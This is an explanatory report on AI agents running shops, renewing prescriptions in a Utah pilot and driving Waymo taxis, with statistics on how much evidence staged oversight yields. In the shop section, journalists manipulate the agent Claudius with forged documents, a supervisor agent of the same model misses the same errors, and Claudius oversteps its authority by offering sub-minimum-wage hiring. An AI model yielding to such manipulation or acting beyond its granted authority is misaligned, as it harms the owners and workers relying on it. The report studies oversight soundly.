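Claudius's early pricing was bad even when nobody was trying to trick it. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. A discount for almost everyone also turns small profits into losses. If a snack costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3, a 25% discount cuts the price to $2.25, and the shop loses 15 cents on each one.

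The second phase largely fixed this. Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, and it could collect the customer's money before placing a special order. Anthropic also made it research the price and delivery time of any newly requested product before quoting either, which made the quoted prices higher and the delivery times longer, but realistic. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes. However, it changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and customers had grown tired of asking for discounts, so it isn't possible to tell from the figures how much each contributed.

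Luna appears to be firmer on price. It refused an NBC reporter a discount on a candle, saying "no freebies, even for first-timers", according to NBC News (2026). One refusal to a polite customer doesn't show that it would withstand pressure from a newsroom. Its more serious commercial problem is whether people want the stock, since pricing items above cost doesn't help if they don't sell. SFGate's reporter found board games, soap dispensers and random paperbacks, and no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon.

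Claudius's susceptibility to persuasion has been harder to fix than its arithmetic. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them run a business like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the newsroom's long conversations had filled the context window and crowded out Claudius's goals, and a manager at Anthropic said the model had fewer safeguards than the public version. All of these may have contributed, but the newsroom machine also had a design fault. Customers and owners could change its rules through the same chat, so, as with prompt injection, the model had to work out from the text alone who was entitled to give it orders. A minimum price in the checkout software, which only the owner could change with a password, would have stopped it from giving snacks away, whatever documents the journalists forged.

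### A second agent as supervisor

Anthropic introduced Seymour Cash as chief executive to stop Claudius giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of a customer but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both cost the shop the full price of a sale, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable despite Seymour's management.

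The two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. Suppose Claudius accepts one in ten of the bad deals it is offered, and its supervisor also misses one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad deal in a hundred gets past both. If the supervisor misses exactly the deals that Claudius misses, ten in a hundred still get through, and the second agent adds expense without stopping any more bad deals. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion delivery months ahead, both agents responded enthusiastically, and a human colleague had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

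In the newsroom, Seymour also depended for information on Claudius, the agent it was supposed to supervise. It heard about the board meeting from Claudius and had no company register to check or real director to phone. Any supervisor needs its own source of facts. Clothius worked out better, which Anthropic thinks was partly because it had a separate job, leaving Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

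### Working for an agent, and buying from one

According to SFist (2026), Luna didn't tell applicants at the start of their interviews that their boss would be an AI. It failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find a worker at the last minute. It watches the shop through security cameras and revised the staff handbook after seeing an employee on a phone during a quiet period.

One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, according to Slashdot, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Luna tracks deliveries and writes to vendors while the staff do the physical work. Luna repeatedly asked the clerk to pick up a coaster that was really an electrical cover in the floor. He sometimes ignores its requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave customers alone. Still, he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. In Stockholm, the barista Kajetan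 Grzelczak told AFP that "ordering isn't really her strong suit", according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. He displayed the cooking oil and canned tomatoes that Mona had ordered as a "wall of shame".

In August 2026, Luna's shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, which Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* links to its early tolerance of the lateness. Over several months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs then told it to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Headlines said the AI had fired its first human, but Luna only recommended the dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said a human boss would probably have acted much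 sooner. Slow enforcement leaves punctual colleagues to cover the gaps, and in this case the timing of the dismissal depended on when somebody at the lab stepped in.

Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so the lab bears the loss if Luna runs out of money.

Customers mostly lose time. SFGate's reporter wanted an Olipop soda but had to order it from Luna by telephone because the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it to him directly. Luna first told him that the shop didn't sell lollipops. An NBC reporter had trouble buying a candle because Luna asked which one and the candle had no label. A customer from across the street found the voice "too AI-y". But many visitors to the Stockholm café were amused, and the Journal's staff came to treat Claudius as an odd colleague.

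There is less on record from suppliers. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own words from 13 days after the opening, mentions consignment deals, good relations with local artists, and vendors who stopped replying. The artists and vendors might describe these dealings differently.

### How far a small shop resembles an ordinary firm

Ordinary firms have let software make certain decisions alone for years. Supermarkets reorder goods automatically when stock runs low, and card issuers decline suspicious payments before anyone looks at them. Each system makes one kind of decision, using data the firm already has, within limits a person has set. Luna and Mona also had to choose the goods, prices and staff.

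Official statistics are a poor guide to how many firms have gone further. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey mainly covers whether firms use AI and what for, so a company whose agent issues refunds unsupervised can look the same in the results as one whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters. Some firms have publicly set clear limits, as the big US banks did for outside agents.

A firm deciding which refunds or booking changes to delegate can learn more from repeated tests of those jobs, like the ones Li and colleagues ran, than from a shop's profits. But the shops do support CoworkerBench's finding that competent agents overstep their authority. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

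The shops' profits and losses are the results that apply least to other businesses. Anthropic's staff and the Journal's reporters were trying to make the machine fail, which most customers don't do, and the models in the 2025 shops are now old. There is also no matching shop run by a human, and many people lose money in their first months of retail. In some ways the agents' job was easier than running a normal business, because curiosity brought in customers and Andon Labs helped with the San Francisco lease and permits.

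The types of failure are a better guide, since several recurred across different models and businesses. An ordinary firm that lets an agent make connected decisions for months should expect it to forget some of its own rules and to encounter people who forge documents. The firm would also have more money at stake than a shop selling snacks from a fridge.

More agent-run businesses are likely because Andon Labs began offering its platform, Pion, to outsiders in September 2026. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports the lab's view that its shops will eventually make money, and its warning that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents unless strong automatic monitoring comes first. The lab now has a product to sell, so its optimism deserves more skepticism than its warning. Luna's employees have guaranteed pay and a human review before dismissal because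 Andon Labs chose to provide them, and other companies that hand their shops to agents would have to choose to do the same.

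## Prescription renewals without a doctor in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah has let a company called Doctronic test an AI agent that renews prescriptions for people who have run out of refills. The plan is to take doctors out of individual decisions in stages, as results come in. Mona's order of 6,000 napkins cost the café some money, but an agent that renews the wrong medicine can cause an injury that a refund can't undo.

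### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Doctronic's proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes the agent's procedure. A patient who needs more blood pressure pills creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification service. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches her verified identity. It then queries Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

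Next, the agent asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it is causing side effects. It also asks about allergies, recent illnesses, blood tests and everything else she takes, and checks for harmful interactions. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise it refers her to a Doctronic doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can also refer the renewal to one. According to Medical Economics (2026), a renewal costs $4, and patients the agent doesn't clear get a free video visit.

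The agent can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs it can renew, for conditions such as asthma, diabetes and depression, and the state has since removed two. The list excludes injectable drugs and controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. Patients must also see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the agent has very little agency, however much autonomy it eventually gets. Because it makes the same kind of decision each time, it is far easier to test than an agent running a café.

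### What the state agreed not to enforce

Only licensed professionals may prescribe drugs in Utah. In 2024, the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office), which can temporarily suspend state rules for a company if the regulator of the company's field agrees. The AI office, the Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, although it is still labeled a draft in its heading.

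The division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its agent renews a prescription for a listed drug under the agreed procedure. Privacy law still applies, and patients can still sue.

Utah can't waive federal law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions. Some experts think Doctronic's agent falls under the FDA's authority, but the company regards its work as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

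### Three stages of review

Under the signed agreement, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before a renewal goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the agent sends renewals directly and doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse the referred cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

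Press accounts differ from the agreement. Medical Economics described 250 reviews for each class of drug, but the agreement's figure is 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in the second stage, but the agreement requires doctors to check every decision in that stage.

The state later changed the first rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to the second stage separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

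This matters most for the riskier drugs. Only five of the 192 drugs on the original list are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients had requested every drug equally often, six or seven of the first 250 reviews would have been for those five drugs, and the agent could then have begun renewing blood thinners without a prior check. If the new groups match the original list's nine classes, the first stage now takes at least 2,250 prescriptions.

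The signed agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but unlike Utah's later agreements, it sets no standard for passing. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the terms for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, and the state's AI office describes those for Nolla Health, whose AI treats acne.

| Stage | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
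|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors review everything before it is sent | First 250 patients; no pass mark | First 250 requests; agreement must exceed 98% | Two doctors approve each prescription; at least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions over hundreds of cases |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, every decision | Next 1,000 requests; agreement must exceed 99% | Weekly reviews |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

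Every month, Doctronic sends the AI office the number of requests its agent accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, any complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. It must also report harm from a renewal, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a serious reaction will probably go to a hospital, which has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the company doesn't alert the patient's own doctor to a renewal, although Surescripts receives the data.

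Under the acne pilot's stricter rule, the company must report a severe reaction within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing everything. Doctronic's signed agreement has no such deadline and no automatic return to full review. Either side can end the pilot, and with it the waiver, at any time and for any reason. Otherwise, the waiver lasts 12 months unless it is extended.

### The first five months

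In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, the doctor wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second doctor looked at the case. The second doctor usually thought the renewal was fine as it stood, so at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

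Out of 1,000 requests, the agent would recommend about 720 renewals, and the first doctor would accept 655 of them. The second doctor would accept 43 of the remaining 65, leaving 22 that neither was ready to approve.

The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the approval rate but never lower it. If both doctors had needed to approve each renewal, the rate could have been at most 91%. Both figures are below the 98% that Legion must exceed at the same stage, although the two pilots may count agreement differently.

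According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, the reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. That is the right comparison, since doctors differ. But the published figures can't confirm this claim, because second doctors reviewed only disputed cases.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a drug, the reviewer would often have no way of knowing. The same problem arose when Seymour Cash supervised Claudius.

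The state has started an independent evaluation, but its slides include no findings. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that another outside team had deliberately attacked the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then. Doctronic itself rated the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" or lower.

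Doctors thought that 69% of the agent's referrals were right and 31% were overcautious. So about 19% of all requests needed a doctor, even though the service is meant for routine renewals, and about 9% went to one unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The AI office welcomed the agent's caution and said it was in no rush to reduce it. Tuning the agent to approve more would weaken the existing evidence, which comes from a more cautious version.

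### What 250 cases can show

News reports of the results give percentages but not the number of cases, so the agreement's threshold of 250 serves as an example here. Suppose 250 patients each get one renewal and none suffers serious harm. If each renewal has the same small probability *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. If the true rate were 2%, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing no serious harm in 250 renewals, so a rate that high is hard to believe. If it were 1.2%, the chance would be about 5%, the usual statistical cutoff.

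The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* cases without a harmful event, the highest rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from setting (1 − *p*) to the power *n* equal to 0.05, where *p* is the rate of harmful events, and taking logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

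For 250 renewals, the limit is 1.2%, or one in 83. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would seriously harm 120 patients. The true rate is probably much lower, but the reason for thinking so is what doctors already know about these drugs, not the 250 cases. Ruling out rarer harm takes many more:

| Rate of serious harm to rule out | Renewals needed, with no serious harm |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 83 | 250 |
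| More than 1 in 417 | 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages as signed, at one renewal per patient) |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

One serious injury among the 3,000 would raise the limit from one in 1,000 to about one in 630. If doctors review 10% of renewals in the third stage, the agent will have handled 300,000 by the time they have reviewed 30,000.

Comparing the agent with doctors requires even larger samples. Suppose doctors' renewals seriously harm one patient in 1,000 and the agent's harm two in 1,000. A study would need about 23,500 renewals of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Driverless taxis drive millions of miles, so they can produce evidence on that scale, but a pilot in one state may take years to produce it.

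Another limitation of the first stage is that a doctor checks each renewal before the pharmacy gets it, so a record without patient harm reflects the work of both the agent and the doctor. Judging the agent alone requires counting the recommendations that would have been dangerous if nobody had checked them. By the rule of three, if doctors find no dangerous recommendations among 250, as many as one in 83 of the agent's recommendations could still be dangerous. This estimate also assumes that doctors catch every dangerous recommendation, but their attention may fade after a long run of sound ones.

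The second stage will be the first real test of the agent acting on its own. Doctors will still review every decision, but by the time they find a mistake, the patient may have taken the pills. The signed agreement sets no deadline for these later reviews.

### Who pays for a harmful renewal

Doctronic's signed agreement leaves patients free to sue the company and protects the state from the cost of claims, but it has no insurance clause. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap.

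The AI office now says its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability and require them either to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure. Doctronic says it has the first such policy anywhere, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

The two options protect patients differently. A company that insures itself pays claims out of its own money. That may be safe enough with a large hospital group, but a patient who wins a case against a start-up could find that it has no money left to pay her. An outside insurer gives her another source of payment and has a reason to demand safeguards, since it has to cover the claims.

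However, an insurer has little evidence for setting a price. Suppose a serious injury costs $500,000. If one renewal in 83 caused such an injury, the expected cost would be about $6,000 per renewal. If one in 100,000 did, it would be $5, still more than the $4 fee. A record of 250 harmless renewals is consistent with both rates, so the insurer has to draw on experience with human doctors or protect itself by excluding some risks and capping what it pays. Patients would need to see the policy to know how much it protects them.

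Each renewal also carries the name of a licensed doctor, whom the AI office describes as accountable for it. The signed agreement weakens that accountability by promising that the licensing division won't discipline a doctor who relied on the agent only by being the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. The patient could still sue the doctor, but a court would have to decide how much care doctors owe to patients whose cases they may never have looked at. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that, mostly because nobody has asked them to, courts haven't worked out whether the company behind the AI is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor would be.

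### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, called in a letter for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

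| The board's objection | The state's reply |
|---|---|
| The board heard of the agreement only after the system was live | Several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch, and the board can help assess results and future proposals |
| Every refill requires a clinical reassessment of dose, side effects and interactions | The agent makes such an assessment, and a doctor reviews every renewal in the first stage |
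| Patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years | Patients must see a doctor at regular intervals, in person or by video |
| Financial motives overrode patient safety | The state has no stake in any company's success |
| The state should suspend the pilot pending discussion | It will continue because doctors check every decision, and the state can change or cancel it |

The state had a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, since a doctor was checking every renewal. But that reason can't justify the later stages, when renewals go out before a doctor sees them. The American College of Physicians objected to this, saying an AI should not approve renewals unless a doctor reviews them at the time.

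The state's AI office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients to doctors. However, Doctronic still has a financial interest in making fewer referrals, because it must provide a doctor for a free video visit but not for an automatic renewal. The board's members have a financial interest too, because they belong to professions that the licensing rules protect from competition.

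The state also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. The board later ratified the letter unanimously at a public meeting, according to minutes published by the State of Utah.

The board's complaint about consultation was well founded. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news. Since then, the board has set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals.

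### Health records, and how doctors renew prescriptions now

Another criticism, which the AI office takes seriously in its memo, was that the agent decides without the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her kidney function, blood pressure or recent diagnoses. A patient on an antidepressant may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since starting it, which can make the drug unsuitable. Another doctor may have stopped a medicine that still looks active in the pharmacy's data.

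The memo compares this with how people get renewals now. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests and gives each one limited attention. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, usually without earlier records. A Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of a drug already on file, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The agent may well ask more questions than some of these doctors and pharmacists do.

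The AI office concedes that the comparison is limited. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. The agent has only a typed conversation, and it treats chronic conditions, for which a long record is most useful. The office also acknowledges that national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited, so there is no measured human standard for the agent to match. Having independent doctors review the same requests without seeing the agent's recommendations could provide one.

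The office considered three options and chose the middle one, in which Doctronic recommends that patients share their record or have a visit, and asks why if they decline. The strictest option would have required Doctronic to retrieve the patient's record or hold a free video visit before renewing a prescription. The office rejected it because, by one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and the rule might shut out the people who most need the service. The third option was to leave the rules unchanged.

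The memo's main argument for the middle course was that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. Other parts of the memo undermine this argument. It proposes that patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots have current lab results on file, and that patients on the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. It also lists metformin, a common diabetes drug on Doctronic's list, among the drugs for which kidney results are relevant. A sounder policy would require records for these drugs and only encourage them for drugs such as allergy tablets.

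The memo does propose stricter rules for some drugs. Before renewing one of those three clot-preventing drugs, the agent would ask about unusual bruising, other signs of bleeding and planned surgery, and would refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. It would never renew a short course of steroids on its own. The memo also recommends dropping flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the state has done so.

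Refusing a renewal can harm patients too. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. How much of that the agent could prevent is unknown, and about three months into the pilot the AI office had no robust evidence of benefits. Patients who can renew without seeing a doctor may also miss other preventive care. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups.

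### More pilots, with doctors still checking

In October 2026, Utah approved three more health AI pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will handle refills, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy. Nolla's acne service, which starts at $4.99 a month, is the first in Utah in which an AI writes initial prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

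Letting Nolla's AI write first prescriptions may be safer than letting Doctronic's AI renew existing ones, even though a first prescription sounds like a bigger step. Nolla's AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. The wrong cream might irritate someone's face for a week, while a blood thinner renewed for the wrong patient could cause bleeding in the brain. The AI office says it demands more evidence when harm would be greater and harder to undo, so renewals of the blood thinners on Doctronic's list should face the strictest tests.

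Outside experts approved by the AI office will now vet new proposals, of which the state's slides mention about 40. In March, Stanford Law School criticised the lack of any plan to independently evaluate Doctronic's system once it was in use.

Doctronic has moved more slowly than it hoped. In July, the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still checking everything. In its published answers from October, the AI office explains what Doctronic must do to reach the second stage, but doesn't say that any group of drugs has reached it or whether the pilot would continue after its first 12 months, which ended that month. None of these accounts describes a renewal that reached a pharmacy before a doctor had reviewed it. The delay is mildly reassuring, because the state responded to early doubts by lengthening the first stage.

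## Driverless taxis and the value of a long public record

Unlike a few hundred prescription renewals, hundreds of millions of miles of driving can rule out rare injuries. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. It reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Companies that run such cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can compare the cars with human drivers.

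### What the car decides and who helps it

The passenger chooses the destination, and the car decides which lane to take, when to yield and how to get past a double-parked van. Engineers call this Level 4 automation. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) explains that such a vehicle does all the driving without needing a person on board, but only under specified conditions, such as certain places and weather.

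In an unusual situation, a driverless car can contact a remote worker for more information about its surroundings. Waymo calls this remote assistance, and says an outside audit found that it follows good industry practice and that the cars still count as autonomous. Federal crash data don't distinguish remote assistance from remote operation, in which a person steers or brakes from a distance. Waymo's safety record therefore reflects the work of both the cars and the remote staff, just as the early results in Utah reflected both the agent and the doctors who checked it.

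### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to an estimate of how often human drivers would crash in the same places.

| Crashes involving | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

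To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers count police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where the taxis run and divide by the miles people drove there, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, since about 32% of these aren't reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

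The company designed this comparison itself, but it publishes the list of crashes, and its method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Teoh and colleagues of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, used a different method. They read the written accounts of 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes.

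The two studies differ widely on how often people crash. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense districts, and the institute does neither. The institute also left out Waymo's minor crashes. The human rate is therefore uncertain, but the two methods, despite their different assumptions, produced almost the same overall reduction in injury crashes. Results for single cities are less reliable. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there.

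Waymo also compares well with human drivers on insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features.

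Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes in the institute's data, so there were fewer people to hurt. Empty cars can't explain the similar reduction in airbag deployments, because the airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car.

The average driver may not be the right comparison, because that average includes drunk and distracted people, while a robotaxi often replaces a professional driver. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says that claim is wrong. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious or fatal crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so small differences in what each side counts as serious could change the result substantially. Waymo argues that no public data allow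 a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The institute's data can be used to check this. On the surface streets it studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the more familiar national figure of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which isn't comparable because it includes freeways and counts deaths instead of vehicles.

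By the rule of three, a fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive about 136 million miles (3 divided by 0.000000022) to show that its rate of fatal crashes per mile is below the human rate. The 3 rises to 4.74 after one fatal crash, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
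| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

One or more of Waymo's three or so serious crashes may have been fatal. The 271.3 million miles would be enough if one was fatal, but just short if two were. The number of serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time.

A smaller advantage would take longer to detect. If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes were half the human rate, the company would need to drive roughly a billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a difference. At its pace in the first half of 2026, it would reach that total around 2030.

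### How permission widened, and how Cruise lost it

California, like Utah with its prescription agent, grants permission in stages. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy its cars. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may charge fares. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, but only six have ever received a permit to test without one.

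California first let Waymo test without a driver in 2018, but only in parts of five towns south of San Francisco, according to Automotive Fleet. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. Freeway rides followed in November 2025 (James, 2025). That month, the DMV also approved a much larger area of California for Waymo, but the utilities commission took until August 2026 to approve the accompanying passenger safety plan (CPUC, 2026).

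Since April 2026, California has required companies to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). At the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, an average driver would have about an 83% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The testing can therefore expose a car that drives badly, but the distance is too short to show that a car drives better than people.

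In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits on the grounds that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. In 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis soon afterwards.

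Since the DMV gave both reasons, nobody can say whether Cruise would have lost its permits over the crash alone. But a regulator that relies on a company's own reports can't safely let the company keep operating after it hides something, however well its cars drive. Waymo is under federal investigation because one of its cars hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, but it has kept its permit. The child had only minor injuries, so the case isn't closely comparable to Cruise's.

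### School buses, floods and closed lanes

Waymo has recalled its software several times since late 2025. Because the company owns the whole fleet, it can update the cars or restrict where they drive without sending them to a garage.

| Recall | What the cars did | Response and result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were flashing | Waymo had updated the software in November; more incidents followed |
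| May 2026 | Slowed down for deep water on faster roads but didn't stop | Waymo restricted the cars while it worked on a permanent fix |
| June 2026 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Waymo made changes, but cars entered closed lanes again that autumn |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Waymo stopped all freeway rides; it had no permanent fix by the end of the month |
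| November 2026 | Didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand | Waymo fixed the software before filing the recall |

Austin's school district counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses, Michigan Public (2025) reported. One happened while a student was still in the road. Waymo said an update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, but the district then reported five more cases, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). These incidents show that the problem remained, but not that the cars got worse, because the fleet also drove far more miles after the update than before it.

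The freeway problem also came back. NHTSA's record of the June recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the problem to the cars sometimes failing to recognise a construction zone and sometimes giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo later recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Two days later, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo could continue its service on city streets.

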